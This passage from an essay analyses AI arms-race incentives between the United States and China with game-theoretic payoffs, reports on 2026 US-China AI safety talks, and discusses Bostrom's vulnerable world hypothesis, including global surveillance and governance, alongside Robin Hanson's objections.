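With the beliefs in the top row, the country faces a prisoner's dilemma and does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. Believing that a race is very dangerous would change its choice only if it thought racing together was worse than letting its rival win. A government that fears human extinction might well think so. Replacing the 1 with −1 makes it better to hold back when the rival races.

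Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant strategy once the winner may be unable to dominate. This is true only in the narrow sense that, in the third row, racing and holding back are equally good for the country if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Otherwise, it still does better by racing.

The beliefs in the last row turn the dilemma into a problem of trust. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, so this threshold is illustrative, but the case for cooperation depends on both the benefits they add and some confidence that the rival will hold back.

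A credible threat of sabotage would make racing alone less attractive. An American pause might raise *q*, because China would have less reason to fear that the United States was about to dominate it. A declared American race would probably lower *q*.

China's intentions are therefore one of the main points of disagreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They contrast this with Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears. However, a country can change its plans quickly or hide them.

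### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting restrictions on it, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, and the next round would be in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

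In China's account of the meeting, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Misuse is probably the easiest subject for them to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have dangerous models. Limiting their own AI development would require much more trust. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that the countries share a risk but expected them to compete.

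By early December neither government had announced any limit on its own AI development as a result of the talks. Modest talks can still prepare for a larger agreement, as the 1958 meeting on detecting nuclear tests did for the 1963 test ban treaty.

### Bostrom's case for global governance

A treaty on CFCs or AI deals with only one danger. Bostrom argues that such treaties can't protect a civilisation that keeps inventing things, because nobody knows which technology will be dangerous next. A general solution would have to fix both the limited policing and the limited global governance of the semi-anarchic default condition.

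Strong global governance would deal directly with Type-2a vulnerabilities. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also make reluctant countries cut emissions in a Type-2b case, or police dangerous biotechnology in a Type-1 case.

Bostrom thinks it would be risky to wait for a clear emergency before building such institutions. Countries can take decades to negotiate and ratify an agreement, while a new discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. The superpowers feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still managed only limited disarmament.

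To show what complete protection against Type-1 dangers might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, whose feeds AI monitors for signs of an attack. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He suggests that governments could build such a system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits this would make it easier for a future government to become totalitarian.

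A world authority would carry a similar danger. If a destructive ideology or a special interest group took control of it, no independent country would be left to try something better. Bostrom calls this a "single point of failure". Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of surveillance would reduce the danger, but he doesn't claim to know how well such safeguards would work. Many people would consider it a disaster in itself if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, but Bostrom notes that this would in theory be enough for his argument.

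Suppose strong global governance would halve a 10 per cent risk of devastation, and permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation. Such governance would then be worth having only if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either number with any confidence. Bostrom does not conclude whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and says only that vulnerability to new technologies is an additional reason in favour of such governance.

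His conclusion that governance would solve these problems is also partly true by definition, since he uses "governance" to mean institutions that can reliably solve the gravest conflicts between states. The draft AI treaty would not create such institutions, because the United States and China could each block the council's decisions or withdraw. The treaty would therefore bind the two most important countries only for as long as both wanted it to.

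The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but says almost nothing about its downsides, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson thinks the future may also bring new downsides, and that a fair comparison has to look for both.

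He also doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to do great harm, because he has never seen data showing this. He cites Anders Sandberg, who found that the most powerful weapons had become far deadlier over the centuries, but that nuclear weapons were no deadlier per dollar than an AK-47 rifle and needed large teams to support them. This is good evidence against a steady rise in the danger from individuals. It is less relevant to a sudden discovery like "easy nukes", which no earlier trend would predict, or to a race between powerful states.

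Hanson's broadest concern is that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme but unlikely scenarios can justify almost any increase in power, and equally extreme scenarios of tyranny can justify the opposite. He would rather improve governance so that it brings more of the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks. Bostrom's practical advice is more modest than his thought experiments. He suggests starting with the fields where a dangerous discovery seems most likely, for example by tracking key biological equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work with it, although he expects such measures to cover only some of the dangers.
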